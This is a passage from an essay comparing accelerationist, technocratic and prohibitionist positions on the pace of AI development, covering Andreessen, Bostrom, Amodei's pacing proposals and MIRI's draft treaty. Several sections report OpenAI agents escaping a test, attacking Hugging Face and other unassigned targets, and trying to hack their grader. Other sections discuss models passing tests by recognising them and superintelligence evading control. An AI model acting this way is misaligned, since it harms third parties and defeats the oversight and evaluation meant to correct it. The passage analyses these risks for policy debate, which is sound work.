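Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is a constant of nature. When ΔS is large, the process almost never runs backwards, which is why ash does not turn back into a log. But the formula only compares a process with its own reversal, so it does not rank all possible futures by the entropy they would produce. That would also require knowing how easily matter can get from its present state to each of them, and thermodynamics does not settle how fast things happen. A log can lie in air for years until somebody lights it. This gap is a problem for the movement because its whole programme concerns speed.

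A reader who commented under the original post asked why anyone should care, even if the universe does favour intelligence. He imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the soil, the woman has good reason to find another doctor. As David Hume argued, a description of how things are cannot by itself tell us how they ought to be. The e/acc text also shifts from saying that nature favours matter that turns energy into entropy to saying that civilisations turn energy into "utility". Most people want utility, but a process can produce a lot of entropy, as a forest fire does, without producing anything people want.

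Accelerationists have two possible replies. One is to accept the conclusion, however strange. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?* suspects that a committed believer would see love, friendship and the wish to survive as humanity's rebellion against the universe's real goal, and e/acc as the effort to suppress it. This is a critic's guess, and few supporters would want to defend that view in public.

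The better reply treats the argument as advice. Beff Jezos and bayeslord warn that a civilisation that tries to stay the same will fail because more adaptable ones will overtake it, so anyone who wants intelligence to survive should keep it growing. This is reasonable, but the reason to act is the desire for intelligence to survive, and physics provides only the prediction about competition. The argument also doesn't establish how fast to go, since a civilisation could keep adapting and still test its more dangerous inventions first.

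### What markets know, and what they cannot repair

The market argument is much older and stronger. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on another continent use less of it without hearing about the mine. No planner could collect all that knowledge and act on it in time. The same seems true of AI. Nobody knows in advance which uses of a new model will be valuable, and a hospital or a small law firm that tries one learns things a regulator could only guess at. Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top damages everything below. They think even total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to simplify society enough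 for a human mind to understand it.

They also want variety for its own sake, and cite a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. It is easy to restate for companies. Let each kind of company have a market share p and a growth rate r, and let m be the average growth rate of the whole market. Companies that grow faster than average gain share:

dp/dt = p(r − m)

It follows that the average itself rises at a rate equal to the variance, the spread of growth rates around the average:

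dm/dt = Var(r)

If half the market grows at 2% a year and half at 6%, the average growth rate is 4%, and it rises by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster half gains market share. If the halves grow at 0% and 8% instead, the average is still 4% but rises four times as fast. A rule that makes every company behave alike removes the difference in growth rates, so the average stops rising.

This works as long as failed experiments harm only the people who chose to take part, and the market survives them. In Andreessen's own account of market discipline, a seller who loses customers either improves or goes out of business, which requires customers who are still around to stop buying. The price of an AI subscription also doesn't cover the loss to a stranger whose bank account an AI agent empties. Economists call such costs externalities and usually deal with them through liability or insurance,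 but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. And if one experiment could end the whole market, running many different experiments increases the danger. If a hundred independent projects each had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that all of them would turn out safely would be about 37%. The 1% is invented, but any risk above zero accumulates in the same way as projects are added.

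Accelerationists answer that precaution also does irreversible harm. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, and he calls the failure to build it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. It is a good example of a harm that cautious people tend to overlook. But a society can learn from even a bad reactor accident, and the two sides disagree about whether it could learn from an AI accident.

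They also say that a central authority can fail irreversibly, and that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. The first point is a reason to oppose a single world office controlling all advanced AI, but hardly a reason to oppose a safety test that many separate developers have to pass. The second remains largely untested. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes Amodei describing them as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The episode shows that having many agents is no protection if they cooperate, but it does not show how rival companies' systems would treat each other, because these agents all belonged to one company.

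Others deny that there is anything special to repair. An article in Dossier, first published by American Greatness, argues that such breakouts are engineering failures. It says that in every case made public, someone had set up the test environment badly, and that the remedy is better access controls and monitoring. Bad setup explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why they attacked anyone once there. The article also accuses "doomers" of believing that AI is becoming sentient, but most of their arguments do not require this, because a program can pursue the wrong goal without feeling anything. The article does accept that developers must test their systems and sometimes restrict them, which is more than Andreessen conceded in 2023.

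### Who gains from rules, and who dies of them

The argument about regulatory capture persuades many people who have never heard of Nick Land. A licence or a safety audit costs roughly the same for any company, so a large one can afford it but a newcomer may not be able to. Regulators also need expertise, most of which they find in the companies they are supposed to supervise. In time the rules protect those companies from competition. Andreessen puts regulatory capture on his list of enemies, next to monopolies and cartels.

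Amodei gave this argument its best example yet in September 2026, when he called on the leading developers to coordinate on a slower pace and asked for waivers from the antitrust laws that might forbid it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". A week earlier, Huang had accused the developers of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry argues that a slowdown helps the leading companies just as competitors are catching up.

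The accusers have good reason to be suspicious, since competition law exists to stop leading companies from agreeing to hold back. But a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, as smoke alarm makers do from fire regulations. The accusers have interests too, because Gomez competes with Anthropic and Huang sells chips that customers would need less urgently in a slowdown. Altman said that developers could start on common safety work without waiting for an antitrust exemption, which makes the exemption, the most objectionable part of the plan, look less necessary.

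Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, so the cost falls on incumbents. An accelerationist would answer that exemptions shrink as regulators find new things to worry about. That is possible, but it is a reason to write the exemptions carefully. Andreessen would instead trust markets to prevent monopolies, which seems least likely to work at the frontier of AI, where very few companies can afford to train a leading model.

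Andreessen's best-remembered argument is moral. He writes that deaths which AI could have prevented, had someone not held it back, are "a form of murder". He means deaths from car crashes, pandemics, friendly fire in war and diseases that better medicine could cure. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that he published this a week before he was due at a Senate forum on AI. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objected that he was attacking a strawman, since people who want limits on AI usually like technology well enough.

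Andreessen is right that a decision to wait can kill people, and that the victims are easy to ignore because nobody knows their names. But if delaying a cure is murder, so is releasing a system that kills people whom a delay would have saved. His principle alone does not favour any speed, and people dispute how many deaths each choice would cause.

### Machine heirs or cheap goods

Accelerationists agree about what to do now but disagree about the ultimate goal. Verdon's wing has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", according to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Its members call themselves post-humanists and believe intelligence will have to leave the human body for something more durable if it is to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also argue that humans would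 not exist if every earlier species had feared what might evolve from it.

Andreessen wants many more people in the world, and he wants machines to keep serving them. He says the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

Andreessen praises evolution and competition but assumes that humans will stay in charge of whatever competes best, and his only support is a declaration that we have always been the masters of technology. His economic argument, which relies on comparative advantage, has a similar gap. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is better than you at everything gains by buying some things from you, because their time is limited. But a company can copy software, so AI's time isn't limited in the same way. If running another copy costs less than a person needs to live on, trade may still offer that person some work, but not at a wage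 they can live on.

Verdon's wing follows the logic of selection more consistently, but it has to assume that the successors would be worth having. Beff Jezos and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies" with no inner experience, because conscious beings would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this, and nobody has a test for machine consciousness that could provide any. If they are wrong, their programme could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing.

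The split has caused little trouble so far because both wings oppose the same regulations. Some supporters treat the cosmology as optional. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* recommends the movement largely as a strong dose of libertarianism, though its author admits to being more moderate in practice. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that e/acc and effective altruism both put "a thin philosophical veneer" on what the technology industry wanted to do anyway. That description fits Andreessen, whose policies would be the same if he had never read Land, better than it fits Verdon. An investor who only wanted lighter regulation would have no reason to describe humanity as one stage in a longer process.

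### Into the White House and out again

The tech right brought accelerationist policy into government. Andreessen moved towards Trump before the 2024 election. The New York Times attributed this to President Biden's proposed minimum income tax for billionaires, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. After Trump won, several technology investors and founders welcomed the prospect of less regulation, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name.

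Trump made the investor David Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks eased the Biden administration's limits on sales of AI chips to China, which fits a belief in open markets better than a belief that America must win the AI race. He was also a partner in Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. That does not show he did anything improper, but the capture argument is about the risk posed by officials who have investments in the industry they oversee.

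Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, joined the White House as an adviser and shaped Trump's AI Action Plan. Brady (2026) recalls in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* that his appointment caused a row on the right over his support for skilled immigration. Trump's populist supporters thus had a quarrel with the tech right over immigration, separate from any over AI.

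Both men left in 2026. Sacks stepped down in March, when he reached the limit of 130 working days a year for part-time officials, and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Krishnan left at the end of June to start a policy institution outside government, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Neither departure looks like a dismissal over policy. In October Trump made Jay Clayton AI czar. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who worries that AI could cause human extinction, called the choice "a great relief" in *AI #189*, which suggests he does not see Clayton as an accelerationist.

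By then Amodei's call had forced people to say where they stood. Trump rejected any significant slowdown, saying the United States could not give up its lead over China. Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous, but should not demand special regulation in return. He told them that the easiest way to prevent superintelligence was to agree not to build it, Asianet Newsable reports. So he does not object in principle to a slower pace, only to the government imposing one. But such an agreement between the two companies would be the kind of bargain that Gomez calls a cartel.

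Musk, the most prominent member of the tech right, sided with Amodei. This was less of a change than it looked, because he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Huang still opposed the developers' warnings. He sees safety as an engineering problem that they will solve, though Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that he becomes strikingly cautious when asked to suppose that they cannot. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of the major technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It let the developers meet to agree on safety standards and encouraged them to bring in outside evaluators. Accelerationists can accept a voluntary accord, although the 2023 manifesto had named "trust and safety" and "risk management" as parts of a campaign against life.

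It is harder to tell where Andreessen and Verdon stand. The Indian Express quotes neither of them in its collection of responses to Amodei. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm republished *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). That suggests he still stood by the manifesto then, but this was six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

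## Technocrats: let experts set the pace and the rules

Andreessen lists the worldview of the credentialed expert among his enemies. Technocrats would let experts decide how fast advanced AI should develop and what rules its makers must follow. Their idea is more than a century older than the computer, and its history helps explain why so few people now call themselves technocrats.

### From the Council of Newton to the AI laboratories

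In 1803 the French aristocrat Henri de Saint-Simon proposed that supporters of progress should pledge money at Isaac Newton's tomb and elect a "Council of Newton" to direct the advance of the sciences. Twelve of its 21 members would be mathematicians and scientists, and the other nine writers, painters and musicians. He later wrote that France would be crippled if it lost its best scientists, artists and craftsmen, but would hardly notice the loss of its princes and ministers, and the authorities put him on trial for it. Farrell recalls Hayek's glee at how Saint-Simon's "religion of the engineers" broke up into feuding sects. Farrell sees a modern version of the council in the musician Grimes's call for the heads of the main AI companies, and others who understand the technology, to set AI policy as a "Council of Elrond", after *The Lord of the Rings*.

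William Henry Smyth, a Californian engineer, usually gets the credit for coining "technocracy" in 1919. He meant that the people would still rule, with scientists and engineers as their servants. Howard Scott, who led the American Technocracy movement of the 1930s, went further. In the winter of 1932–33, with about a quarter of American workers unemployed, he and his colleagues argued that the price system had failed and that engineers should replace it. They would measure how much energy North America could produce and give every adult an equal share in energy certificates, which would expire so that nobody could hoard them. Specialists would run each industry, and there would be no politicians. The press was fascinated for a few months, until reporters discovered that Scott had exaggerated his engineering qualifications. The plan also had a deeper problem, which was that measuring how much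 steel a continent can make doesn't reveal whether people would rather have bridges or pianos.

Weyl revived the word "technocracy" in 2022 and applied it to AI. His "Synthetic Technocracy" includes both the people who build AGI and the people who fear it. He lists organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Yudkowsky's institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and says they all value optimisation, efficiency and meritocracy and dislike populism.

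"Technocrat" is mostly a critic's label, and many of the people critics call technocrats would reject it. Amodei, for instance, writes that society must have a say in how AI is used. The label is still useful for describing a view about who should make certain decisions, as long as it doesn't imply a dislike of democracy.

Rule by experts is also different from rule by AI. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, worries that people will come to treat a superintelligence as infallible, just as nobody checks a calculator's answers. He imagines a system that has already eradicated several diseases and then, during a pandemic, proposes sacrificing a small group of people to save millions. He calls government by such a system a "technocratic theocracy". Uyar is speculating and has no evidence on whether people would obey. The technocrats discussed here want human specialists to keep control of the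 machines, although the distinction would weaken if those specialists relied on AI to do their checking.

### Why experts

Drivers can tell whether a car's brakes work, but outsiders have a much harder time telling whether an AI model could help somebody make a virus, or whether it has learned to pursue a goal its makers never intended. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Voters and most legislators cannot check any of these things.

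Legislators are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

Slowness matters less when a society can correct its mistakes, as when a legislature repeals a bad law. With some technologies, the first mistake could leave no chance to correct it, so somebody has to get the answer right beforehand. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it could not, and few other people could have checked their work. In 1954, American physicists wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would play little part in a thermonuclear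 test. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and fallout reached inhabited islands. Even so, the physicists were much better placed than the public to do both calculations.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom made the strongest argument for far-reaching control in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", which he circulated in 2018 and published the next year. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot put a ball back. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, which is why only states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity.

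Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sets out the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to stop crimes before they happen, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will do almost anything. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

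Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million would use a home-made nuclear weapon, that is roughly 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore considers near-total surveillance, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI flags suspicious behaviour to officials. He gives the device the Orwellian name "freedom tag". He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that the same powers could support a permanent tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, questioned whether the world is becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

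The argument is strong because it depends only on one cheap and terrible invention, not on a prediction about AGI. An AI model with published weights that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would come close to being such an invention. But nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and the remedy would be dangerous even if it does not. The argument supports control but doesn't show that experts should exercise it, since a police state could hand out the tags just as well. The case for experts is that somebody has to recognise a black ball before anyone uses it.

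### Tests, thresholds, licences and inspectors

Capability evaluations are the usual starting point. These are tests for dangerous abilities, carried out before a model's users discover them. In a biology test, one group of beginners might work with the model and another with only the internet, while evaluators compare how far each group gets. A test of this kind can prove that an ability exists. It is much harder to prove that one doesn't, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. There is also a statistical limit. Suppose a model behaves safely in n independent trials. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from

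(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred failure-free trials rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million such trials, and they have to resemble real use. AI models can also interfere with the test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them.

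A threshold is a measured level that triggers an obligation. For example, if a model can substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon, a rule might require its developer to protect the weights against theft by a foreign state before using the model at all. Some laws instead base the threshold on the amount of computing used in training, because a developer can calculate it in advance. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

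The computing threshold at which rules apply is a political question. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, puts it at 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York, compared with about 10^27 for today's leading models. It also reports an unconfirmed claim that Anthropic has circulated draft legislation with the 10^25 threshold, which would cover companies far behind the frontier. Amodei maintains that the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

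A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer. An AI developer might argue that the model is not capable of serious harm, that the surrounding controls would stop it even if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. The last claim is the hardest to support, and developers will need it most as models become more capable. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. But a safety case can become mere paperwork, as it did for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and an official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

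Licensing gives an authority the power to refuse permission for an AI model. By the summer of 2026, the United States had already used a similar power without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of the Anthropic models. A licensing law would not necessarily have been stricter, but it would have let the companies know the criteria beforehand and appeal afterwards.

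National licences have no force abroad, so technocrats often propose copying one of two international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries' nuclear facilities, whereas CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research itself with money from its member states. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the IAEA in 2023. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, and AI inspectors could do the same with advanced chips, which sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Finished models are harder to track because the weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a portable drive. The IAEA also missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991, while its inspectors were checking the sites Iraq had declared. A CERN for AI would reduce the commercial race by moving frontier research into one shared laboratory, but that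 laboratory would hold more power than any company does now.

### The two calls for "pacing"

The technocratic position took its current form in 2026, when people at the leading AI companies began to ask for help in slowing down. On 28 July, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of these companies. Willison gives a total of 1,324. The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

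The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI itself carries out AI research. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", in a sentence highlighted by the programmer Manton Reece (2026). It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and would have gone somewhat further. The modest wording probably helped attract signatures, but it left open who would use the tools and when.

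Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment (getting AI to pursue its makers' aims) on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face made him think that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

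Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states, as far as compliance could be verified. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards at once because laws take time.

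Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing even if it knows that its rivals have slowed down. But if the signatories mean what they say, they may be in an assurance game, in which each would prefer to slow down as long as the others do. Embedded evaluators could then be enough, because they would give each company reason to trust the others. In a true prisoner's dilemma, somebody would also have to punish cheating.

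By November Amodei was relying less on trust. On the day that Altman and Brockman proposed limits agreed among developers, he argued for legislation because a single defecting company could endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out what he wants the law to require:

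- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release, and public disclosure of serious incidents;
- tests by a government agency or by organisations it licenses, with power to block training, internal use or release;
- evaluators embedded in every frontier company;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one;
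- safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities, and power to stop a model that doesn't meet them.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for carelessness even if they complied with the rules. But he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

The waiting period is the newest idea. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would still allow up to 26 generations of self-improvement a year if training took no time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce that to between four and six. A wait doesn't limit how much a model can improve in one generation, so a company could still make an enormous leap. The proposal therefore also needs the last item on the list, which depends on somebody being able to measure what a new model can do.

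### What makes an expert the boss

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he denies that this gives them any authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists should get more votes, Estlund objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argued that even if economists do know best, reasonable citizens could doubt it, and that this alone makes it wrong to expect everyone to accept their authority. Elsewhere he considers a single wise person instead of a group, which makes it easier to see that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to command.

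Estlund's critics have several answers. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in an article discussed in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that ignorant or irrational voters are not entitled to power over other people either. Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy, which seems right if any reasonable doubt is enough to rule out a form of government. *Estlund on Epistocracy* concludes that Estlund's argument blocks only some kinds of expert rule, though it accepts that greater expertise does not always justify greater authority.

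*Authority and Expertise* raises a more practical objection. Obeying experts helps people only if they can identify the right ones, and in a divided society different citizens will have reason to trust different experts. In AI, for example, Hinton and LeCun shared computing's highest award for the same line of research, but Hinton signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while LeCun considers the risk negligible. Anyone who wants to follow the experts on AI must first choose between them, which takes some of the judgement the experts were supposed to supply.

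These objections are strongest against the Council of Newton and Howard Scott. Amodei is asking a legislature to empower an agency, so Estlund's question has a reasonable answer. Estlund writes in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he never meant the question to be rhetorical and that some bosses are legitimate. An inspector can point to a law that gives her the job and limits her powers, passed by legislators whom voters can remove. This arrangement is close to what Smyth meant by technocracy in 1919.

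But legislators cannot delegate everything to experts. The law would let officials block a model that presents an "unacceptable risk", and deciding what is acceptable is not a technical matter. A virologist may be able to estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause an epidemic, but her expertise doesn't determine how large a chance is worth taking to get a cancer drug three years sooner. The "well-defined administrative process" Amodei asks for would help prevent arbitrary decisions, but legislators would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Congress also cannot delegate power over other countries, so an international body would need treaties.

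### Who decides what "safe" means

Critics also complain that the experts are too alike. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence became a political priority because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power", not because experts broadly agree that it is urgent. He points to effective altruists who moved into public bodies, including members of the British government's AI taskforce. Oldenburg and Papyshev accuse Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark of favouring government by experts over wider democratic debate. Hot Air makes the charge more crudely, claiming that Anthropic has built or funded the only organisations able to evaluate its rivals.

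Hot Air relies heavily on gossip about personal relationships and doesn't identify any evaluation that someone distorted. O'Sullivan's evidence about money and careers is more solid, but a well-funded movement may still be right about the danger. The evidence is relevant, though, to what experts look for. Amodei's mandatory tests would cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security, but not discrimination or the treatment of workers, which many critics would put first. A narrow set of tests is easier to supervise, and other laws can deal with other harms, but people with different backgrounds would probably have chosen different ones.

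Independent evaluators are the usual remedy, but their effectiveness depends largely on who hires them and what they are allowed to see. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and doubts that the tests would have "teeth". He also thinks companies could write their reports to satisfy the law without changing anything important. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Access alone does not ensure that supervisors act on what they find. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had identified serious problems before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough.

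Drug and aviation regulation show that democracies can let specialists make life-and-death decisions and remain democracies. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide because there was too little evidence that it was safe. Her refusal spared thousands of American families the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere, and Congress then tightened the law. A generation later, AIDS activists argued that the agency's caution was killing patients who could not wait, and the FDA created faster routes to approval. In both cases specialists judged the evidence, but the public had a say in how much proof to require.

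Aviation is a less encouraging precedent for technocrats. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be under the same pressure to rely on the companies it oversees, and it would have less evidence to work from. Aviation regulators have investigated accidents for a century, and the FDA can compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, but there are no past superintelligences to test a safety rule against.

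## Prohibitionists: no one should build superintelligence yet

Prohibitionists would ban superintelligence until somebody has worked out how to control it. They doubt that anyone could learn from accidents with it as aviation regulators learn from crashes, because the first one could kill everybody. Many also think regulators are weak and companies careless, but their main objection to expert management would remain even if both improved. They believe no institution knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so even the best inspector would not know what to look for.

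Miotti, the head of ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". This is true only if the extra time would not produce a solution, and Amodei thinks a year or two of alignment research might help a great deal. Prohibitionists can respond by citing Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

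### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the best-known case for a ban in their 2025 book of that name. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Machines can become far better than people at predicting events and steering them, and companies are trying to build such machines.
2. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the results improve, and nobody can read the system's aims from the numbers.
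3. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, whether or not it feels anything.
4. Those goals will differ from the intended ones. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplies energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none.
5. A superintelligence with such goals would want energy and materials that people need to live, and it would win any conflict over them. Humanity would die as a side effect.
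6. Engineers would have to prevent this at the first attempt, since no test on a system too weak to take over shows what a stronger one would do. They are not going to be ready in time. *(Technocrats reject this premise.)*

Amadori and colleagues point out that many leaders of AI companies agree with prohibitionists that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would outmanoeuvre any human attempt to stop it. These leaders are more optimistic, however, that someone will find a reliable method of control first. They expect to study increasingly strong models, correct the faults they find and apply the lessons to later models.

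Prohibitionists and technocrats can both cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had given them, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But OpenAI then contained the agents and investigated, which is how technocrats expect to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that this works only if the system cannot prevent the investigation.

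The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks because developers can test a model, look at some of what happens inside it and train it again, whereas natural selection could not inspect a brain or foresee artificial sweeteners. Yet a capable model may behave well because it recognises a test, in which case the test reveals no bad behaviour for retraining to correct. The argument better supports serious doubt about whether developers can control superintelligence than the certainty in the book's title.

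A ban does not require certainty, though. If each of the six premises were 80% likely and independent of the others, the conclusion would still be about 26% likely. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT, has put the risk at 50%. Such estimates are personal judgements and should not carry much weight. Amadori and colleagues, for example, list Hinton's estimate as 50%, while Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports it as 10–20%.

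### Two conditions for lifting a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Hinton, Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice among the signatories.

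The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, wrote that this was not a ban "in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. That describes only the first condition. The second gives the public a veto, which technocrats' proposals lack. The public could refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it was safe, perhaps because it would leave most people without work or influence.

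The statement leaves open who would judge whether either condition is met. Since Yudkowsky puts the risk of extinction above 95% and LeCun dismisses it, a scientific consensus could take decades. Some signatories would probably welcome the delay. Others may have signed because the text was so short that they didn't have to agree on anything else.

PauseAI, a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for more. It wants a treaty to halt the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can build them safely and under democratic control, with an international agency to supervise them. Frontier developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so the treaty would stop their main work at once. A ban on superintelligence alone would let them continue until they approached superintelligence, if that threshold could be defined.

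### What the drafts would cap, and who would check

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of what today's leading models use, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023) into a declared facility. The coalition's technical body would track chips and inspect sites. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against violators and countries that refused to join.

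The draft would also ban research into more efficient training, because a fixed cap loses its effect as methods improve. Suppose that building a superintelligence today would take M times more computing than the cap allows, and that better methods halve the requirement every h months. The cap then holds for

T = h × log₂ M

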